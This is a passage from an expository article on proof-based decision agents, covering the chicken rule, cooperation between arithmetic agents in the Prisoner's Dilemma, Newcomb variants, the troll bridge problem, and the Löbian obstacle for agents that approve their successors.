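2. Suppose that PA also proved a different payoff for action 1, such as A = 1 → U = 42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. The same goes for action 2.
3. If PA refuted any action, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it does not take. PA would then have proved a false sentence. Since PA is sound, it refutes neither action.
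4. The agent therefore passes step 1 of its algorithm, finds exactly one payoff for each action, and takes action 1.

The argument uses the soundness of PA at line 3. If the agent takes action 1 although PA proves A ≠ 1, then PA is unsound, but it does not follow immediately that PA also proves A = 1, which would make it inconsistent. Slepnev first wrote "inconsistent" and changed it to "unsound" after a reader corrected him.

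Consistency assumptions are still enough if the agent checks the actions in a fixed order. Suppose it checks action 1 first. If PA proves A ≠ 1, then □(A ≠ 1) is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA also proves that the agent then takes action 1, so PA proves A = 1 and is inconsistent. For action 2, PA would have to prove that the first check failed, which is a Π1 claim. PA+1 can prove this because, by the argument above, Con(PA) implies ¬□(A ≠ 1). So if PA proves A ≠ 2, then PA+1 proves A = 2 and is inconsistent. With two actions, the consistency of PA+1 can therefore replace soundness in line 3.

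PA cannot prove the conclusion of line 3, because if PA is consistent, there is no sentence that it can prove to be unprovable. PA also can't prove that the agent takes one box. If it did, it would also prove A ≠ 2, and the agent would take both boxes.

A stronger theory can settle the matter. *From halting oracles to modal logic* translates such agents into formulas of GL, so we can analyze them with the same chain of worlds used for PrudentBot. An action counts as refuted at a world if the agent does not take it at any lower world.

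| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted actions | both | two boxes | neither |
| Agent's action | one box | two boxes | one box |

At world 0 every sentence counts as provable, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes one box. As a result, "the agent does not take both boxes" counts as provable at world 1, and the agent takes both boxes there. Each action now occurs at some lower world, so from world 2 upwards the chicken rule does not apply and the agent chooses by payoff. PA+2 therefore proves that the agent takes one box, while PA and PA+1 do not.

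### What the agent gains from the rule

A reader of Slepnev's post observed that a program that always returns 1 also wins in Newcomb's problem. But Slepnev's agent uses the same code in many universes. Whenever PA proves the exact outcome of every action in one of these universes, the agent takes the best action. Slepnev calls this optimality relative to a formal system.

Someone could scramble the code of U so that the agent's copies are hard to find. If PA proves that the scrambled program always returns the same value as the original, then PA proves the same payoffs and the agent acts as before.

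Nesov also noticed that, since PA refutes none of the actions, adding A = a to PA gives a consistent theory for every action a. Each theory describes what would follow from its action, even if the agent will not take it. He soon came to think less of this construction. One could get the same theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent one whose behaviour PA cannot determine, but anyone who can find every copy of the agent in order to replace it has already solved the problem of how the world depends on the agent.

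Step 2 fails if PA proves no payoff for some action. A reader proposed counting such an action's payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that an agent could do this but did not want to call it optimal. Such cases often arise in games between different players, for which he had no good solution.

### An agent that is a formula of PA

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan 2012) turns the agent into a formula of PA, as Barasz and colleagues later did with theirs. The agent needs no oracle, because the formula contains the provability predicate. No program can compute the agent's action in general. If one could, PA would prove what the agent does.

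The agent receives the code number of a universe and an index, 0 or 1, that tells it which player it is. Write A₀ and A₁ for the two players' actions, C or D, and U₀ and U₁ for their payoffs. Player i follows the first of these lines that applies:

1. If PA proves Aᵢ ≠ D, defect.
2. If PA proves Aᵢ ≠ C, cooperate.
3. If there are numbers a > b such that PA proves (Aᵢ = C → Uᵢ = a) ∧ (Aᵢ = D → Uᵢ = b), cooperate.
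4. Otherwise, defect.

The first two lines are the chicken rule. A lemma sets out when they apply, and PA proves all four parts of it:

- **(i)** If PA proves Aᵢ ≠ D, then PA is inconsistent.
- **(ii)** If PA is inconsistent, then Aᵢ = D.
- **(iii)** If PA proves Aᵢ ≠ C, then PA+1 is inconsistent.
- **(iv)** If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, then Aᵢ = C.

Parts (i) and (iii) follow by carrying out the above argument about the order of checks inside PA. The step from □(Aᵢ ≠ D) to □□(Aᵢ ≠ D) uses D3. Part (ii) holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so line 1 applies. For part (iv), suppose PA+1 is inconsistent. Then PA proves its own inconsistency, so by part (ii) it proves Aᵢ = D and hence Aᵢ ≠ C. Since PA is consistent, by part (i) line 1 does not apply, and the agent cooperates by line 2.

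### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Let both players use this formula in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating pays 2 or 0 and defecting pays 3 or 1, depending on the other player. (Nisan subtracts 1 from every payoff, which changes nothing.)

The main step is to show that PA proves A₀ = A₁, and one way to do this uses Löb's theorem. If PA proves A₀ = A₁, then it also proves, for each player, that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Both players then cooperate by line 3 unless the chicken rule applies, in which case parts (ii) and (iv) of the lemma imply that their actions are equal. PA therefore proves □(A₀ = A₁) → A₀ = A₁, so by Löb's theorem it proves A₀ = A₁.

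Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, and Slepnev commented that it should not be necessary. In a later comment Nisan gave a proof that does without it. Reason in PA, and assume for now that PA+1 is consistent, so that the chicken rule does not apply:

1. Suppose A₀ = C. By line 3 of the rule, there are a > b for which PA proves (A₀ = C → U₀ = a) ∧ (A₀ = D → U₀ = b).
2. If a is neither 0 nor 2, then PA proves that as well. It also proves that a cooperator gets 0 or 2, so it proves A₀ ≠ C. Part (iii) rules this out.
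3. If b is neither 1 nor 3, then PA similarly proves A₀ ≠ D, which part (i) rules out.
4. The only remaining pair with a > b is a = 2 and b = 1. Cooperating pays 2 only if the other player cooperates, and defecting pays 1 only if the other defects. So PA proves A₀ = A₁.
5. PA then proves that player 1 also gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. By line 3, A₁ = C.

The same argument with the players swapped shows that if A₁ = C, then A₀ = C. So the actions are equal if PA+1 is consistent. If PA is inconsistent, both players defect by part (ii), and if PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both cooperate by part (iv). These cases cover every possibility, so PA proves A₀ = A₁ without any assumption.

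In the proof, a and b are variables of PA, because the agent's rule requires only that some suitable numbers exist. Step 2 therefore needs the general laws x = y → □(ẋ = ẏ) and x ≠ y → □(ẋ ≠ ẏ), where ẋ and ẏ stand for the numerals of x and y, and not just PA's ability to check that particular numbers differ. These laws are instances of φ(x) → □φ(ẋ), the form of provable Σ1-completeness with free variables. They replace Löb's theorem here, though the lemma still uses D3.

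Since PA proves A₀ = A₁, it proves that each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Nisan assumes that PA+1 is consistent, so the chicken rule does not apply and both players cooperate by line 3. For this game, it is enough to assume that PA is consistent, because if PA+1 were inconsistent, both players would cooperate by line 2.

Two FairBots also cooperate, but in their case PA proves that they cooperate, whereas here it proves only that the two players act alike. If PA proved that these players cooperate, it would prove Aᵢ ≠ D, and both would defect.

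### Games that treat the two players differently

Line 4 makes the agent defect by default, so Nisan also considered the game with C and D exchanged, in which both players do best if both choose D. The agents should choose D here, but exchanging the letters in the proof does not show that they do, because they choose D only if PA has no proof that C gives a higher payoff.

The proof considers three pairs of payoffs that would favour C. Two would mean that PA proves what the other player does, which the lemma excludes. The third would mean that PA proves the players act differently, and then both would find that C has a higher payoff and choose it. So in every case the actions are equal, PA proves this, and it proves that C has a lower payoff than D. A further proof that C has a higher payoff would refute one of the actions. If PA+1 is consistent, no such proof exists, and both players choose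 D. Assuming only that PA is consistent would not be enough in this game, because if PA were consistent and PA+1 inconsistent, both would choose C.

Small differences between the players can prevent cooperation. Suppose player 1 makes the two chicken checks in the opposite order. The chain of worlds gives the following actions in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
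|---|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | D | C | D |
| Player 1 | C | D | D |

At worlds 0 and 1, each player defects exactly when the other cooperates. At world 2, cooperating therefore seems to yield 0 and defecting 3, so both defect. At higher worlds, defecting no longer has a single provable payoff, because it yielded 3 at one world and 1 at another. Both players still defect, by line 4. If PA+1 is consistent, the two checks never apply in reality, but their order determines whether PA can prove that the players act alike.

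### Agents without an explicit chicken rule

Some later versions of the agent have no separate first step. Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, writes the agent and its universe as sentences of PA that refer to each other. In his simplest example, someone offers the agent chocolate. A means that it says yes, and U that it gets chocolate:

U ↔ A and A ↔ □(A → U).

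PA proves A → U from the first rule, so the agent says yes and gets chocolate. If the offer changes so that saying no earns the chocolate, the first rule becomes U ↔ ¬A, and A → U is equivalent to ¬A. The second rule becomes A ↔ □¬A, whose solution is □⊥. If PA is consistent, A is false, so the agent says no and again gets chocolate.

In Newcomb's problem, Slepnev's agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that taking one box leads to it, and then whether PA proves that taking both boxes does. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

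The best outcome is getting the contents of both boxes, which a perfect predictor makes impossible. PA can prove that taking one box leads to this outcome only if it proves that the agent does not take one box, and in that case the agent takes one box. The second question works the same way for taking both boxes, so the first two questions are the chicken rule in another form. The third question is whether taking one box leads to the million alone. PA proves that it does, so the agent takes one box.

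This method requires a best outcome that no action can achieve. An agent that tests a high enough payoff first is safe from spurious proofs, as Benson-Tilsen showed for the five-and-ten problem. If payoffs have no upper limit, the agent has no highest payoff to start from.

### Why an optimal agent needs the rule

With unlimited payoffs, an agent that lacks the chicken rule fails in some very simple universe, one that looks up the agent's action in a table and returns the payoff listed there. The agent learns about its universe only by asking the oracle whether PA proves sentences of the form A = a → U = u, and it must halt for every combination of answers it could receive.

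PA proves the true payoff of each action from the table. As with Benson-Tilsen's agent, the oracle therefore answers yes for each action either for the true payoff alone or for all payoffs.

Suppose an agent has two actions. Let X be the action it takes when the oracle answers yes to every question about both actions, and let Y be the other. If PA is consistent, it does not prove that the agent does not take X. PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, every answer is yes and the agent takes X. A proof in PA that the agent does not take X would therefore give a proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

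Now consider the case in which the agent receives yes only for the true payoff u of X, but for every payoff of Y. The chicken rule would have it take Y. Suppose it takes X instead, and let the table pay u + 1 for Y:

1. Reason in PA, and assume that PA proves A ≠ Y. Then all the answers about Y are yes.
2. The answers about X are either yes for u alone or yes for everything. The agent takes X in both cases, so A ≠ Y.
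3. PA has therefore proved □(A ≠ Y) → A ≠ Y, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ Y.
4. The agent takes X and gets u, although Y would have paid u + 1.

Step 2 uses Σ1-completeness. Once the oracle's answers are fixed, the rest of the agent's run is an ordinary computation that halts, so PA proves what the agent does in each case.

An agent that does best in all these universes must therefore take Y when PA refutes Y, and it already takes X when every answer is yes. PA then refutes neither action, so the agent learns both true payoffs and must take the better one. For more than two actions, induction using D3 and the internal form of Löb's theorem gives the same result. The agent must check the actions one at a time, and only the payoffs of actions it has already checked may influence which one it checks next.

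The argument does not rule out an agent that runs forever on some combination of oracle answers that never occurs, yet still does best in every simple universe. It also establishes little about games, where a second agent may have its own oracle. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that the other agent's oracle answers yes to every question. It may therefore be unable to prove any payoff.

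### Predictors and agents with different oracles

In the versions of Newcomb's problem above, the predictor runs the agent's code. If the predictor instead has to reason about the agent, an agent with more computing power can do worse. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses this problem, described by Gary Drescher and known as "agent simulates predictor". An agent that can work out the prediction knows what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

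The problem can be made precise by giving one side more computing power and the other stronger axioms. Jessica Taylor suggested a version with oracles at two levels. Let T be the theory whose axioms are those of PA together with every true Π1 sentence. No program can list these axioms, so an ordinary halting oracle cannot always decide what T proves. A second-level oracle can, because it decides whether programs that call a halting oracle halt.

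The other side has an ordinary oracle for ZFC, which is strong enough to prove that T is sound. Suppose that φ is a combination of Σ1 and Π1 sentences with "not", "and" and "or". Then ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if T proves φ:

- If T proves φ, then φ is true, because T is sound.
- If φ is true, write it as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of Σ1 and Π1 sentences. One alternative is true. Its Π1 parts are axioms of T, and T proves its Σ1 parts by Σ1-completeness. So T proves φ.

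If an agent asks an ordinary oracle a fixed finite list of questions, the statement that it takes a given action is a Boolean combination of Σ1 sentences, since each yes is a Σ1 fact and each no is a Π1 fact. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box if its theory proves that the agent takes one box. The agent, like the one in Slepnev's second model, looks for proofs of the best outcome first.

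| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's theory | ZFC | T |
| Predictor's theory | T | ZFC |
| Agent's action | one box | two boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the predictor has the second-level oracle, ZFC proves that the prediction is correct, and therefore that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking two leads to $1,000. If ZFC also proved that an action led to anything better, it would prove that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then take it, which cannot happen if ZFC is sound. The agent therefore takes one box, T proves that it does, and the predictor has filled the box.

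When the agent has the second-level oracle, T proves that the opaque box is full or proves that it is empty, whichever is true. If it is full, T proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the highest payoff T proves is $1,000, for taking both boxes. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument can be formalized in ZFC without first establishing which case holds, so ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

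The side with the second-level oracle relies on T being complete for these sentences, which ensures that there is a proof of the other side's action to find. The side with ZFC lacks that oracle, but it can reason about the other side's conclusions because ZFC *proves* that T is complete and sound for these sentences. PA could not replace ZFC because it does not prove the soundness of T, which would imply Con(PA), and it proves its own completeness only for Σ1 sentences, whereas the actions here also depend on the absence of proofs.

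## The troll bridge problem

Slepnev's agent with an oracle chooses well in Newcomb's problem even though PA cannot prove its own consistency. In the troll bridge problem, the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Staying is worth 0 and crossing is worth 10, but if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. *Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) describes the troll as punishing agents that cross "for a dumb reason", such as a proof in an unsound theory.

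Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. Their mathematical core is the earlier example in which action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The simplest agent for the problem is also the same. It crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing yields 10:

cross ↔ □(cross → U = 10).

### The proof that crossing is disastrous

Let B be the sentence cross → U = −10. Reason in PA, and assume both □B and that the agent crosses:

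1. By the agent's rule, □(cross → U = 10).
2. The payoff cannot be both 10 and −10, so this and □B give □¬cross.
3. Crossing is a Σ1 fact, so □cross.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □⊥.
5. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so U = −10.

PA proves □B → B, so by Löb's theorem it proves B. If the agent crossed, steps 1 to 4 would show that PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the agent stays and gets 0.

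A calculation in GL confirms this. Given the troll's rule, cross → U = 10 is equivalent to cross → ¬□⊥, so the agent's rule becomes cross ↔ □(cross → ¬□⊥). The solution is □⊥, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

Demski's sketch is looser than the proof above in two places. First, Demski infers that PA is inconsistent as soon as PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, but it follows only that the agent does not cross. A comment on the post points out that part of this step is missing, and a reader supplies it. Second, Demski applies Löb's theorem under the assumption that the agent crosses. Another reader objects that this is invalid in general, because A → (□B → B) does not imply A → B. For instance, if A is □B → B, the first formula is trivial and the second is not. The proof above avoids this problem by including the assumption that the agent crosses in B, so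 PA proves □B → B with no assumption left open.

### From crossing to a proof of crossing

Step 3 uses the fact that if the agent crosses, PA proves that it crosses. D3 is enough here because this agent's crossing is equivalent to a sentence of the form □φ. If the agent is instead an ordinary program that outputs "cross", the step needs provable Σ1-completeness.

Demski's own agent compares the payoffs it can prove for each action and takes the action with the highest. It may therefore cross partly because it failed to find some other proof, and then its crossing need not be Σ1. The reader's repair covers this case:

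- From □¬cross, it follows that □(cross → U = 10), since a false premise implies anything.
- By D3, □□(cross → U = 10).
- PA proves that the agent crosses if it finds a proof of cross → U = 10, so □cross.

This version applies D3 to the existence of a proof instead of to the action. It works for any agent that crosses whenever PA proves that crossing yields 10, even if the agent might also cross for other reasons.

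The argument depends on D3. Suppose the agent and the troll both use a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 but not D3, so that PA easily proves that ⊥ is not "provable". PA then proves that the troll will not blow up the bridge, and hence that crossing yields 10. The agent finds this proof, crosses and gets 10. But this troll tests a condition that PA can trivially refute, so the agent has not solved the original problem.

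Giving the agent a stronger theory helps only if the troll still checks the consistency of PA. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that the bridge is safe and crosses it. If the troll checks the consistency of PA+1 instead, the original proof applies with PA+1 in place of PA.

### Agents that cross by default

In the comments, a reader objects that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski's agent stays in this case, and the argument fails for an agent that crosses. Demski replies that the troll can be changed so that it also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses by default, though he had not checked the modified proof in detail. He also thinks that a decision procedure that works well only with the right default action would need some way to choose that default in advance.

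Some agents that cross by default fail even against the original troll. One such agent crosses unless PA proves cross → U = −10. If PA proves that this agent stays, then PA trivially proves cross → U = −10, so the agent stays. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent stays. The resulting proof of cross → U = −10 is spurious in the same way as the proofs in the five-and-ten problem.

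The usual remedy is the chicken rule. Let the agent also cross whenever PA proves that it stays:

cross ↔ □¬cross ∨ ¬□(cross → □⊥).

The solution is again □⊥. The chicken rule removes the proof that the agent stays, but PA still proves that crossing leads to −10, because the agent now crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Demski calls this a "catch-22" because agents need the rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule exposes them to the troll. The simplest agent already follows the rule, since a proof that it stays is also enough to prove that crossing yields 10.

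### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse. An agent that cannot tell whether PA is consistent should arguably be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but this agent evaluates crossing as if doing so could make PA inconsistent. Demski does not fault the agent for staying, because it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

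*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* locates the mistake in the step from the action to the proof search. The search causes the action, so inferring "its search succeeded" from "the agent crosses" is logically valid but goes from effect to cause. In a causal graph, one can work out what an action would do by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Nobody has an equally good method for logical facts, and comparing proof lengths does not provide one. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some limit, PA proves both that crossing is good and that it is bad, and the proof that it is bad is much shorter.

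The opposing view is that the agent correctly understands what kind of agent it is. One reader restates its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. On this view, anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. Another reader agrees that an observer can draw this inference but argues that the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

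Demski illustrates his worry with chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the rest, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. In the discussion he concedes that a bad-looking move can be real evidence of bad moves to come. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because of those expected mistakes. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning is sane rather than circular, since its inability to ever prove the bridge safe gives it an independent reason not to cross.

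The dispute is partly about which conditional should guide a choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action, while causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates the action by its effects. Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Crossing is similarly evidence of an inconsistency, and a proof-based agent adds "I cross" to its axioms much as EDT conditions on an action.

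### The probabilistic version

An agent that uses probabilities can weigh the risk that PA is inconsistent, so it lacks the proof-based agent's reason for not crossing. If a safe crossing is worth 10, a collapse is worth −10, and the chance of collapse is 1%, the expected value of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's probabilistic agent assigns probability 0 to everything its theory refutes. If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, and if it gives staying probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if they tie. The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities, and they also prevent division by zero when the agent calculates an action's expected payoff. The troll now destroys the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0.

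Let □ stand for provability in the agent's theory and B for cross → U = −10, as before. Assume □B, and suppose that the agent crosses:

1. Either the agent gave crossing probability 0, or it expected more from crossing than from staying.
2. It is certain of B because B is provable. If it gave crossing a positive probability, it therefore expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and would have stayed.
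3. So it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll destroys the bridge.

This proves □B → B, so B follows by Löb's theorem. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it does not cross. The proof has no step from crossing to □cross, because the troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing rather than to an inconsistency in PA. D3 is still needed for Löb's theorem.

Demski points out that the agent would not cross even if a collapse meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would collapse if it crossed, however small a probability it assigned to an inconsistency. He considers this "an outright mistake" and a stronger objection to EDT than the purely logical version of the problem.

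A reader doubts that the proof applies to an agent that does not know every theorem. Such an agent may not have found a proof of B, even if one exists, and may cross because it expects to gain. If □ means "the agent's own search finds a proof", the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replies that agents with limited searches can satisfy a bounded version of the theorem, but agrees that this needs further assumptions, since a limited search might miss the relevant proof.

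### Exploration and logical induction

Crossing at random now and then does not let the agent learn that the bridge is safe, because Demski has the troll punish random crossing too, as crossing for a reason other than that it is a good idea. If B is provable, an agent that explores this way crosses only while exploring or because it gave crossing probability 0, and the bridge collapses in both cases. The Löb argument then works as before.

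Demski contrasts the logical agent, which refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, with an agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning. The learning agent may never learn to cross if the troll punishes its exploration, but if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses every time and never has reason to stop.

The case is less settled for logical induction, a market-like method of assigning probabilities to sentences, presented in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al. 2016). *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) sketches a proof that an agent using such probabilities eventually refuses to cross, even if it started with a favourable opinion of the bridge. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

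*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) calls this proof "sketchy" and reports that the bridge might be passable for a variant of logical induction. The Löb argument requires the agent to believe B if a proof of B appears. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders could profit without risk by betting on a proved statement, which would raise its probability. If each trader can place only a limited number of bets, the probability of B may stay low, and the agent may cross. In his later post, Demski says that a logical-induction agent that explores can cross successfully for a long time and then stop on the day it finds the proof, but he omits the proof of this claim.

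### Attempts to cross the bridge

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski 2021) argues that such looseness about logic is not a satisfactory solution, because an agent could then improve its beliefs by respecting proofs more closely and make worse decisions as a result. Demski wants an agent that becomes certain of whatever it has proved and still crosses the bridge.

His proposal separates two expectations that EDT treats as the same. The agent's conditional expectation is what it expects given that it crosses, and this must agree with any proof of B. Its counterfactual expectation is what it thinks would happen if it crossed, and this may stay at 10 even if B has a proof. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation. Assuming □B therefore no longer shows that the agent would cross only for a bad reason, so this argument no longer gives a proof of □B → B in PA, and Löb's theorem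 can't be applied to derive B. Without a proof of B, the conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two expectations differ only in the hypothetical case where B has a proof, which never arises.

Demski argues that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations need to agree in practice, because an agent whose expectations differ will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Eisenstat originally presented the troll bridge as an argument for a broad form of CDT, which permits almost any counterfactual beliefs, but later accepted Demski's objection. The remaining problem is to find rules that make the two expectations converge with experience without forcing them to match in every hypothetical case. Demski suggests several approaches but had not constructed a theory that achieves this.

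The troll could also punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski considers that version uninteresting, because it punishes every agent that does not follow EDT, and agents that follow EDT do not cross.

A reader proposes that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the dangerous proof, or return to its earlier beliefs if it has already found the proof. Demski replies that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. An agent that returns to its earlier beliefs must also change something to avoid repeating the same reasoning, and it may be able to work out from that change what it was supposed to forget.

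*Musings on Exploration* rejects the case against EDT, at least for agents that explore, on the grounds that some version of the troll can probably defeat almost any agent. Demski allows that the problem may be "too hard" to demand a solution, but he thinks a fair version must leave the agent a way to succeed. He also thinks a troll tailored to a decision theory is a good test of it only if the theory's own supporters would agree that the behaviour the troll punishes is unreasonable. He says some supporters of proof-based decision theory do not agree, because they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something its action controls.

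## Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

An agent may have to decide whether to hand its future choices to a new program or a rewritten version of itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that works the same way. They call agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because the same design repeats in each generation. The obvious argument for approval fails if the agent and its successor use the same axioms, even if the successor is an exact copy. They call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

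### What the parent has to prove

Let G be a sentence that expresses the agent's goal, and let b be the sentence that the successor takes a certain action. The successor takes the action only if it finds a proof of b → G in a theory T that contains PA. The parent follows the same rule, so before it builds the successor it must prove in T that doing so leads to G. With □ for provability in T, the natural argument is:

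1. Suppose the parent builds the successor, and the successor takes the action, so b holds.
2. By the successor's code, it has found a proof of b → G. So □(b → G).
3. Therefore b → G.
4. From b and b → G, it follows that G.

T can prove step 2 from the successor's code. Step 3 is an instance of reflection, □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence b → G. The parent needs such an instance for every action that the successor might take.

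If the parent already had the successor's proof, it could check the proof and would not need reflection. But a parent that could work out all these proofs in advance would have no use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do, which they call the Vingean principle.

The argument above doesn't cover the case where the successor finds no proof. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) fills this gap by giving each agent a fallback action. An untrusted component may suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof that this action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The parent now has to prove that the successor does at least as well as its fallback. This is trivial if the successor takes the fallback, but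 if it takes a suggested action, the parent needs reflection again.

### How Löb's theorem blocks the argument

By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only if it already proves b → G. For this argument to justify approving the successor, T would have to prove in advance that every action open to the successor achieves the goal. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the version with a fallback, T would have to prove that the fallback is the worst possible policy.

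The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory whose axioms include reflection for the theory itself, but this theory is inconsistent because reflection for ⊥ is a statement of the theory's own consistency.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each day, it can press the button or wait and face the same choice the next day. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed. If it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

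The obstacle also affects logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent when their language can express self-referential sentences, and proposes two modified logics that avoid the problem.

### Successors with weaker theories

The most direct solution is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be PA, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The theories PA+n form a similar sequence but add only consistency statements, which give reflection for fewer sentences.

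An agent that starts with T₇ can be replaced only seven times, and each successor can prove less than the one before. T₇ proves the consistency of T₆, but T₆ does not, so the successor cannot take an action whose justification depends on that fact. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving one's code unchanged as a rewrite into an identical agent, so in their account an agent cannot justify keeping its own code either.

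They find the same problem in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it proves that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that, if it continued unchanged, it would find a proof that relies on an inconsistency and leads it to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

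Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of infinite sequences of successors, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). In both, every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. In one, each theory proves reflection for the next. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound.

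A version of the button story shows that any such sequence must be unsound. Take a computable sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, where each contains PA and proves reflection for the next. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it. Now reason in Tₙ:

1. If agent n + 1 presses the button, then an agent later than n presses it.
2. If agent n + 1 does not press it, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent later than n + 1 does. By reflection for Tₙ₊₁, this is true.
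3. In both cases, some agent later than n presses the button.

Tₙ has now proved that a later agent presses the button, so agent n waits. The same holds for every n, so nobody ever presses it, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false.

The false sentence has the form "there is an m such that for every y, …", since agent m presses the button exactly when no y codes a certain proof. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentences of this form. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the general result that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

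*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to judge whether a particular action has been justified. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The proposal makes trust easier, but the first agent no longer grants the general permission to act that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted it to grant.

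### Approving a successor for a goal of the form "never"

Reflection is safe for Π1 sentences, such as the claim that a program never does something. As shown earlier, provable Σ1-completeness lets PA+1 prove □φ → φ for every such sentence φ, where □ means provability in PA.

Suppose that a parent reasons in PA+1 and wants to make sure that a machine never opens two valves at once. It considers building a successor that will choose the machine's control program. The successor reasons in PA and installs a program p only if PA proves N(p), the sentence that p never opens both valves. The parent can reason in PA+1 as follows:

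1. Suppose the successor installs p. By its code, □N(ṗ), where ṗ is the numeral for p.
2. Suppose that p opens both valves at some step t. A calculation of the first t steps shows this, so ¬N(p) is a Σ1 statement. By provable Σ1-completeness, □¬N(ṗ).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □⊥.
4. This contradicts the axiom Con(PA), so p never opens both valves.

Because p is a variable throughout the argument, the parent proves that every program the successor could install is safe, without knowing which one it will choose. The proof requires the version of provable Σ1-completeness with free variables. It also assumes that the valves' behaviour is computable from the program, so that a finite calculation can reveal a failure.

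The parent still needs one more axiom than its successor. A theory cannot prove even Π1 reflection for itself, because that includes reflection for ⊥.

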